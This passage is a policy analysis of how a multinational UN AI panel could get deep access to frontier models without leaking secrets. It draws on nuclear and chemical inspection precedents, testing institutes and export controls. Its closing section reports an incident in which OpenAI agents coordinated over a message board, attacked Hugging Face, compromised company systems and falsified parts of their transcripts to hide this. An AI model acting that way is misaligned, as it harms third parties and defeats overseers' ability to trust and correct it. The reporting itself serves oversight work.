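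Answers to repeated questions add up in the same way. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 20 of them can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a system that counts the questions. An AI auditor runs inside trusted hardware, examines the inspected organisation's files and answers a verifier's questions. It encrypts its detailed findings so that only the organisation can read them, and the organisation can produce them later in a dispute. A panel could use such an auditor to ask about internal test reports without reading them. But the panel would have to trust the auditor's judgement, and a skilled questioner might get it to reveal more than the organisation intended.

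Daley cites work on measuring and reducing leakage, but it covered only six narrow verification tasks. He wants researchers to repeat such measurements with many successive queries and with data from other sources added, since a hostile state would have both. A panel's questions would also be broader than those in verification, which usually involves checking whether one agreed statement is true.

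### When the host is a rival

Researchers have broken some kinds of trusted hardware after gaining physical access to the machine. Enclaves protect less well against someone who can open the case and attach equipment than against someone who controls the software remotely. Trask and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail if the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer work together.

The location of the machine therefore determines whose secrets are most at risk:

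| Where the enclave runs | Who could tamper with the machine | What could leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre | The developer or its government | The panel's questions leak, or the developer fakes the results |
| The panel's premises | The panel's staff or the host country | The weights leak |
| An outside cloud company | The company or a government with power over it | The weights or the questions leak |

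A developer that worries mainly about its weights should keep the enclave in its own building. But if Alibaba hosted a test of its own model, as Google did in the pilots, any government that had contributed secret questions about biological weapons would have to assume that Chinese engineers could examine the machine for as long as they liked. Chinese members would have the same worry about an American host. A panel could limit the damage by using questions that would be harmless if they leaked, but it would learn less from them about the most dangerous abilities.

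Even on neutral ground, both sides would still depend on the chip. The enclaves in the pilots used technology from Intel and NVIDIA, two American companies, and a Chinese developer may not want to rely on their assurances to protect its weights. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the biggest obstacle to using such hardware for AI agreements is the difficulty of checking what it really does.

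*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring system that does not need a chip both sides trust. Taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would record fingerprints of all the data that passed. An inspector could later demand a particular piece of data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and have it checked in a separate protected facility. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design suits a treaty between states better than an occasional visit by a panel, because a panel could hardly ask a company to rewire its data centre.

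### The missing adversary

None of these experiments involved a panel member working for a state intelligence service. Carlini and colleagues spent hundreds of dollars and asked permission, while a state agency would have far more money and staff and would not ask permission. The participants in the enclave pilots wanted the procedure to succeed, and nobody reported trying to smuggle anything out. The distillation researchers worked only from the model's answers, but a state-backed member could combine such answers with stolen emails, conversations with engineers and whatever the service already knew about the developer.

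Before admitting a panel, a developer could plant invented secrets in a model, its documentation and its test reports. It could then give a few former intelligence officers the access it planned to offer the panel, tell them to find out as much as they could, and compare what they reported with what it had planted. A few such trials would show which secrets a trained visitor picks up first, but would not give a precise value for r.

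## Older inspection bodies that employed nationals of rival states

For decades, governments have let nationals of rival states inspect nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases. The best-documented damage came from governments that used an inspectorate as cover or attacked its computers. Cases of individual inspectors taking a host's technical secrets home are much harder to find, although a successful spy would leave little trace.

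### Nuclear inspectors and the right to refuse them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, compare plants with their declared layouts and maintain cameras on site. Plant owners may fear that this access will expose their trade secrets, and governments that an inspector will help someone plan an attack.

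*Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the standard agreement between the agency and a state, which dates from 1972. Under it, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. The agency may not pass on what it learns, but it may give specific information to the staff who need it and, where needed, to its Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit.

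The agency also needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. The state may object when it first receives the name or at any later time, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. The agency must then propose someone else, but the state does not choose the replacement. If repeated refusals obstruct the inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to the board.

Iran has used this right heavily. In September 2023 it withdrew its consent for several specialists in uranium enrichment. Grossi (2023), the agency's head, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement permitted it. Iran's foreign ministry called it retaliation for "political abuses" by the US, France, Germany and Britain,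 according to The Jordan Times. In June 2024 the agency's board asked Iran to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2025).

Iran defended refusing inspectors as a sovereign right in a note circulated by the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It wrote that nobody could expect it to have full confidence in inspectors from three European states that had acted against it on the agency's board. It also pointed out that 125 inspectors from various countries still worked in the agency's Iran office.

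Having many inspectors left is of little help if the ones Iran removed understood enrichment best. An AI panel would be even more vulnerable to this tactic, because only a few of its members could interpret measurements of a model's internal states. A developer could refuse two or three people and leave the panel with nobody able to question what it was shown. The developer could also justify the refusals with a security reason that outsiders could not check.

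### Managed access

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors exposed a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA's annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Member states responded in 1997 with a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site.

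In exchange, the protocol gives hosts a right to managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that shield what the inspector does not need to see. A host may ask for it to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. For example, the host might cover a machine but let inspectors test the dust around it for traces of uranium. The host may also send escorts, provided they do not delay the inspectors. The limits must still let the agency give credible assurance that the site hides no nuclear material or activities.

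By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states. The US version is much weaker. It excludes activities with "direct national security significance", an exemption that the government's own analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, calls the National Security Exclusion. The US also reserves the right to decide when and where managed access applies, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021). As a recognised nuclear power, the US did not have to accept inspections, so its participation is partly a gesture. But these exceptions are a bad sign for a panel hoping to see frontier models, if Washington comes to regard those models as it regards its weapons laboratories.

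### A leak from the inspectors

Hosts usually fear that inspectors will leak their secrets, but in the agency's best-known breach, an inspected state was accused of obtaining the agency's own. In May 2025 the agency told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Grossi said that the breach went back a few years and that the agency held both its own assessments and documents from member states. Iran called the charge slander and complained that the agency had produced no proof.

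According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the documents Iran obtained included questions that inspectors planned to ask on future visits. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained them, so the case may have involved a hacker, a staff member or a careless government. A host that knows the questions can prepare its answers, and a developer could do the same if it obtained a panel's unpublished tests.

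Iran in turn accuses the agency of leaking. In November 2026 the head of its atomic energy organisation said Grossi had become one of the country's enemies and was relaying information to the others, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), which reported no evidence for the charge. Israel and the US had attacked Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Such an accusation is almost impossible to disprove, because the attackers had their own satellites and spies and will not reveal which source led them to a target.

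The IAEA (2025) reports that it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety in June 2025 and that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. In November 2026 Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites. It also asked the agency to protect its confidentiality after the US offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The bombing explains the refusal better than any leak does. Still, a reward of that size could tempt an inspector to break confidentiality, since it is far more than an inspector could earn in a career.

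### Chemical inspections and the hackers in the car park

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is a closer precedent for AI, because its inspectors regularly enter private factories. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and whose members include the US, China, Russia and Iran. Part of the treaty, the Confidentiality Annex, sets out how the organisation must handle what it learns:

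- **Classification:** a state can designate the information it supplies as confidential, and staff may see it only if their work requires it.
- **Notice:** at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about a state, the organisation tells that state who the employee is.
- **Secrecy agreements:** staff sign one that lasts for their employment and five years afterwards.
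- **Penalties:** the director-general can discipline staff and, after a serious breach, waive their immunity from prosecution.
- **Disputes:** a special commission hears cases between a state and the organisation, but the organisation itself is not liable for breaches by its staff.

States can refuse individual inspectors here too. One member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and the treaty lists what the host can do to protect itself. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only some of the inspectors to part of a site. It can insist that chemical analysis show only whether particular banned substances are present. For this purpose, inspectors' instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and hides everything else in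 it.

The American chemical industry helped work out these rules and supported the treaty. It had a commercial motive, since the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The US Senate was more cautious and agreed to ratification on condition that no sample taken in the US would go abroad for analysis.

The annex binds the organisation's staff but not foreign intelligence services. In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for hacking its wireless network. Dutch intelligence officers caught them on 13 April, seized the equipment and put them on a plane to Moscow. At the time, the OPCW was working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city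 of Salisbury, and on a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip.

Russia was a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and had nationals on its staff, yet in 2018 the GRU still sent a team to attack its network. One possible reason is that compartmentalisation kept Russian employees from reaching the files. Excluding Russians from the OPCW would not have stopped the team, which was working from a car near the headquarters. Dutch counterintelligence caught them. A panel's secretariat has no counterintelligence service and would need a host country to provide one.

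The Salisbury case also shows how an inspectorate can publish a finding while withholding dangerous details. The OPCW's public summary confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but left out its name and structure, which appeared only in a classified report for member states. This kept the details from criminals but not from rival governments, because Britain had asked the organisation to send the full report to every member, including Russia.

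The organisation's best-known internal leak came from a disagreement over evidence. In 2019, documents appeared online in which former inspectors disputed its conclusion that chlorine had probably killed people in Douma. An inquiry found in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations, and Russia used the documents to attack the organisation. Neither man came from a state hostile to Syria's accusers. A panel that wrote a contested report from secret evidence would face the same risk, because a member who was overruled may feel a duty to publish what they believe the others overlooked.

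### Espionage through the inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the clearest case of a government turning an inspection body into an intelligence operation. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. It also depended on governments for intelligence. The US lent it a U-2 spy plane, and Israel helped it interpret the photographs.

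The Iraqi units that moved documents and equipment to hide them from UN inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein. From 1996, teams from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) carried radio scanners to listen to those units. The recordings could help inspectors find hidden files, but they could also help someone plan a coup or an air strike. In 1998 the US took over the eavesdropping and decided how much of the intelligence to share with UNSCOM.

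In March 1999 The Washington Post reported a separate operation, in which American agents working as technicians on UNSCOM's remote cameras had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed the pictures. The antennas intercepted Iraqi military communications, and the commission's leaders did not know about them. Iraq had agreed to the cameras and could see the masts, but it could not know everything that was inside.

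Iraq had complained for years about spies in the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew nearly all the others so that Iraq could not dictate the nationality of its staff, and the teams returned later that month after Russia mediated. In December 1998 they left again, hours before the US and Britain began bombing. Some of the targets were security units that UNSCOM had studied. This suggested to outside analysts that the planners had used what the inspectors had learned.

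Iraq never readmitted UNSCOM. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. No inspectors from either commission worked in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. The espionage was one of several causes of this gap. Iraq had obstructed inspections from the beginning, and Russia, France and China had grown tired of sanctions. But the espionage confirmed Iraq's accusation and left UNSCOM's defenders with few arguments.

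In Iraq, which Coe and Vaynman used to test their theory, the leak came from the country that had done most to support the inspections, and it travelled in hardware that Iraq had approved. An AI panel's sponsors and equipment could pose the same risk, so a Chinese developer would have good reason to be wary of letting a panel bring its own laptops and testing software. Blix's rule is also hard to apply to panel members who return to jobs in their own countries after each meeting.

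The Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly over one another's territory with cameras, dealt with the equipment better. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the host could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution. The host could also provide its own aircraft for the visitors. A developer could similarly supply the computers for a panel's visit, and the panel could ask to examine them first.

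### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected cheating. In July 2001 the US rejected the draft and the approach behind it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats.

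Drug companies had particular reason to worry about samples, because a company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and a thief can grow the whole strain from a few cells. This makes a microbe more like a model's weights than a drum of uranium, since taking a small sample can amount to taking everything. In 1994 Russian officials toured Pfizer plants under an arrangement mainly meant to settle Western suspicions about Russia's own programme. Pfizer bore the inconvenience and the risk, and had little to gain. The industry's association later opposed routine visits.

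In September 2001, soon after the rejection, The New York Times revealed secret American projects to study biological threats. The CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see how easily terrorists could do it. The US considered the work defensive. Declaring it would have shown enemies which weaknesses worried American planners, and would have invited the accusation that the US was breaking the convention.

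The protocol also failed for other reasons. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, so even a thorough visit might prove little. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that others thought would create loopholes. The new George W. Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral arms treaties. European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the draft, and British trial inspections in the 1990s had suggested that managed access could protect commercial secrets. So although the fear of exposing secrets was a serious objection, it probably would not have stopped the protocol if Washington had believed that the inspections would work.

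*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a recent attempt to measure inspection regimes, also points to the influence of politics. It scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks and the depth of access. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear missiles, scored highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest. Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements among many countries have weaker checks than those between two equals, and that deep access to AI systems will be harder to obtain than reporting.

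The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and their list includes an exception, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had eight parties, counting the European Union, and scored 48.82. Only Iran had to open its nuclear sites, which may be why the others agreed so readily to strict inspections. A panel would have a similar problem, because most of its members' countries have no frontier developer and would risk nothing by demanding deep access.

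### Joint experiments on nuclear tests

In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The Soviet team went to Nevada in August, and the American team went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September.

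The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Instruments that close could also pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the two sides had to agree on limits to what the equipment recorded. The Soviet Union preferred seismographs, and the experiment let both sides compare the methods on the same explosions. The two countries signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

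The arrangement had two advantages that a panel would lack. First, each country was both host and visitor within a month, so each could retaliate if the other abused its access. Second, the visitors wanted only a single number. The experiment probably would not have taken place if political relations had not been improving quickly at the time.

The Group of Scientific Experts took much longer and is a better model for how a multinational panel might work. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, with government-nominated scientists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They worked out how to combine seismic records from around the world to detect nuclear tests. They avoided the most political question by not ruling on whether any particular event had been a test.

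The group began with the least sensitive data. In its first large trial, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged basic measurements, such as the time and strength of a signal. The Soviet Union had long resisted the routine exchange of full recordings but changed its position in 1986. The second trial, in 1991, included full recordings. A third began in 1995, while governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The monitoring network built for that treaty grew out of the group's work. The treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

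No weapons secrets are known to have leaked from the group, but it had few to leak, because seismographs mostly record earthquakes and the scientists never needed to see a bomb. An AI panel could adopt the same division of labour by designing tests and reporting formats for developers to use themselves, but developers could then influence the results.

### Sharing safety devices with an enemy

In the early 1960s, the United States decided to tell the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. This involved no inspection. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines the decision in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that the complexity of a safety technology largely determines whether a state can share it with a rival.

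Americans could explain the principle behind early nuclear weapon locks and leave Soviet engineers to build their own. Later locks were placed deep inside the warhead, where fitting one properly depends on the warhead's design. Helping a rival with these requires long contact between specialists, who must pass on unwritten practical know-how, and each conversation may expose something about either side's weapons. Ding contrasts the Soviet case with later ones, including China in the 1990s, where this was a greater obstacle.

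For AI, this suggests that a developer could safely tell a panel that a safeguard works and describe its principle, but showing the panel how to build it into a particular model would require revealing many of the details the developer wants to hide. The distinction between principle and implementation is less reliable for AI than it was for locks, because a one-sentence principle can itself be the valuable secret.

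### What carries over to AI

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems have had no known major failures, and that states accepted inspectors close to sensitive information. Almost all states disclosed where their nuclear plants were, and the US and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But the successes he describes are in detecting cheating, not preventing leaks. He also applies these lessons to checks on computer chips, which inspectors can count.

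Most of these bodies checked declarations about physical things, such as the amount of uranium in a store, which an inspector could weigh. Both sides knew in advance what would be measured, so they could cover everything else. A panel assessing how dangerous a model is can't say beforehand which details will matter. Unlike inspectors, who left the uranium in place, panel members would also leave with knowledge of any training methods they came to understand.

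A government hosting inspectors could expel them or retaliate if the other side misbehaved, but an AI company hosting a panel has no comparable power over a foreign government. Private firms can accept inspectors, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there the firm's own government signs the treaty, sends escorts and argues with the OPCW on its behalf. Inspectors are also full-time employees who can lose their careers for a breach, whereas members of the UN panel are unpaid and keep their other jobs.

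These differences affect some protections much more than others:

| Protection | Where governments used it | Value for an AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing individual visitors | IAEA, OPCW | High against a known risk, but costs expertise and trust |
| Reading documents on the host's premises | IAEA | High for long documents, low for ideas a visitor can remember |
| Host inspects or supplies the equipment | Open Skies | High, if the panel can check that the equipment is honest |
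| Covering whatever is irrelevant | IAEA, OPCW | Moderate, because nobody knows in advance what is irrelevant |
| Instruments that show only the agreed answer | OPCW | High for narrow questions, low for open ones |
| Publishing a conclusion without the details | OPCW | High against criminals, low against governments that receive the details |
| Secrecy agreements and discipline | IAEA, OPCW | Low for part-time members with other employers |

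Vetting by nationality is the easiest of these practices to copy. If a visiting team could include no American, Chinese, Russian or Iranian members, the UN panel would still have 34 people to choose from, though fewer after removing those who work for competing developers. A host should be able to strike names from the panel's list but not choose the team, as under the IAEA's rules. But the excluded states would have less reason to trust the report, and their hackers could still attack the panel from outside.

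Host-controlled rooms and secure enclaves protect weights and bulky files well, but reporting only a conclusion protects ideas better, because visitors can't repeat details they haven't seen. This works best when the question is as narrow as those in chemical inspections. A panel could ask, for example, whether a model completed an agreed hacking task more than half the time.

Baker also observes that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A panel could likewise start with a model that a developer has already replaced and a short list of yes-or-no questions. If nothing leaked, that would be only weak evidence that the arrangement could protect a new model, since intelligence services would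 have much less reason to attack an old one.

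## Who has deep access today, and how their findings could reach a panel

Government institutes and a few private organisations already test unreleased frontier models. A panel could learn from these testers without visiting a developer. How much it learned would depend on what developers show the testers and what the testers are allowed to share.

### What developers show the British and American institutes

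The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. No British law obliges developers to take part, so the institute depends on their agreement. In September 2025 OpenAI described the access it had given AISI to test its safeguards against biological misuse. Staff could use unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed, and could read internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic described similar access in the same month. Neither company mentioned sharing model weights. AISI had fairly shallow access to the models but saw much more of the defences around them.

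AISI vets its staff individually and does not select them by nationality. In its job advertisements, it has required a basic background check and strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, with higher clearance for some posts. It has also told applicants that it might be able to hire people of any nationality.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* puts the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, some of them on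 models that developers had still not released. (NIST is the standards agency to which CAISI belongs.)

Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other government agencies may join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, which normally require security clearance to enter. NIST says the agreements are partly meant to provide a clear view of "the state of international AI competition." A Chinese panel member would therefore have good reason to think that CAISI gathers intelligence for a competitor as well as testing safety.

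The British and American institutes also tested two models together before release, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The institutes published the results in late 2024, so anyone on a panel could read them.

The US government has since become more secretive. A June 2026 executive order offers it a voluntary preview of certain models before any other partner sees them, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research,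 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A panel that relied on the center would currently learn very little.

### A private organisation with deeper access

METR, the American testing organisation, has had access that developers rarely give anyone. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR prepared private reports as well as the public one.

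METR says on its website that it also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Only a few organisations can do this work. A panel that compared findings from METR, AISI and the Commission might mistake them for three independent opinions when the same people had influenced all of them.

### The network of institutes, and China

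The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 without China. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

In its pilot exercise, the network tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network used testing software that the UK and Singapore had each built. Meta had already published Llama's weights, so the pilot put no developer's secrets at risk. Exercises in 2025 covered ten languages and then AI agents, including their tendency to leak sensitive information and their ability to hack. The network has learned a good deal from these exercises about making tests comparable across countries, but much less about how governments, even friendly ones,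 would share secret findings.

China has its own testers. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the technical standard behind it lists 31 risks, most of them about prohibited or discriminatory content and people's rights. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests closer to the panels' concerns, covering hacking, biology and chemistry, deception and self-replication. A think tank under China's industry ministry has also collected voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with foreign institutes. A panel could approach these organizations as partners, but they have disclosed less than AISI or CAISI about any access to unreleased models.

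### The European Commission

The European Commission, which acts for 27 allied states, is the closest thing to a multinational panel with a legal right to look inside a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and to evaluate the models itself (Article 92). It can order an evaluation if the documents do not show whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk to the whole Union.

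The Commission may ask for access through the ordinary programming interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to cover a model's internals, although the article does not name weights. The Commission may appoint independent experts to act on its behalf, including members of an advisory scientific panel with up to 60 seats. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

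To protect trade secrets, the Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, keep source code and business secrets confidential, and delete the data when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality agreement. The UN panel is not a regulator and has no such agreement, so the Commission could give it little more than a conclusion with the secrets removed.

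RUSI contrasts the Commission's published legal powers with the secret American threshold. It adds that developers are reluctant to open up to the AI Office because it is a regulator. A company may be more willing to tell an adviser about a weakness than to tell an office that can fine it. The UN panel can't fine anyone, which is one of its few advantages when it visits a company.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute a demand from the Commission to see an unreleased model.

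The European arrangement shows that experts of many nationalities can have a right to inspect a private company's model. But the Commission's permanent officials are normally EU citizens, EU law binds them, and their governments are not preparing to fight one another. None of these conditions holds for a panel with American, Chinese and Russian members.

### Export controls and classified findings

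US export rules might prevent a developer from admitting a multinational panel. Under these rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. This is called a "deemed export", and it can occur when a visitor inspects equipment, reads a document or listens to an engineer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists export controls among the limits on what a developer can show an auditor.

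The rule exempts published information and permanent residents of the US. The Iranian member of the UN panel, who teaches in Pennsylvania, might therefore face no restriction or a very strict one, depending on immigration status. A developer can also apply for a licence to show technology to a particular person. The US government would then effectively decide which panel members could see an American model.

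In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. After that, no control specific to weights was in force, though the government kept its general powers over exports that could help foreign armed forces or weapons programmes.

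On 12 June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick used export powers in a new way by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid breaking the order, according to RUSI. The interruption was temporary, but the order went much further than the ordinary rule because it barred even shallow access, meaning use of the models, and made no distinction between allies and rivals. A similar order could exclude as many as 38 of the UN panel's 40 members overnight, including Bengio, its Canadian co-chair.

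China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, and its secrecy laws give companies good reason to ask officials before showing foreigners anything sensitive. A panel would probably need permission from the US government for an American host and from the Chinese government for a Chinese one.

Classified findings are even harder to share with a panel, because no licence can solve the problem. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model worked out part of a bomb design during a test, its answer could be classified as soon as it was produced. No such automatic rule covers biology or hacking, and the US government classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls. The results of a company's own test of a model's biological abilities may therefore remain unclassified, while the results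 of the same test run by CAISI in a classified facility may be classified.

A panel might therefore be able to discuss a company's biology results before the government became involved, but not afterwards. Security clearances would not solve this, because the US grants full clearance only to its own citizens, and no clearance exists that both the US and China would accept. A panel of mixed nationality can read only what a government has declassified.

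### A worked case: the brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used evidence from others' deep access in its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face breach. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the evidence consisted of disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research.

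METR had the closest view of anyone outside OpenAI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also answered questions and supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps.

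OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases METR flags.

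The agreed scope left much of the panel's account without an outside check:

| What the panel describes | METR's check |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face in July | Transcripts and messages |
| Agents tried to hide what they had done | Transcripts, about 7% of which agents had falsified in places |
| Agents misbehaved in training from May onwards | Outside the scope |
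| Agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems | The later compromise was outside the scope |

OpenAI's handling of the incident was also outside METR's scope. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that an internal team noticed as early as late May that agents were using a message board. The panel had to rely mostly on the company to explain why nobody stopped them then. METR neither saw OpenAI's own report before publication nor checked it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that some matters remained undisclosed.

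This imbalance may have influenced the brief's conclusions. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model, and that it reads motives into text the agents produced. Outsiders had over a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning but no comparable record of managers' decisions. Whether or not the critics are right about AI agents, a panel working from such material will have more to say about the agents than about the company.

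METR writes that it knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. The UN does not review or approve the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). However, the panel's independence could not restore anything OpenAI had already removed from METR's report.

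The panel published its brief 26 days after METR's report and added almost no risk of a leak, because it relied on published evidence. It also learned about a system that no customer could have tested. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

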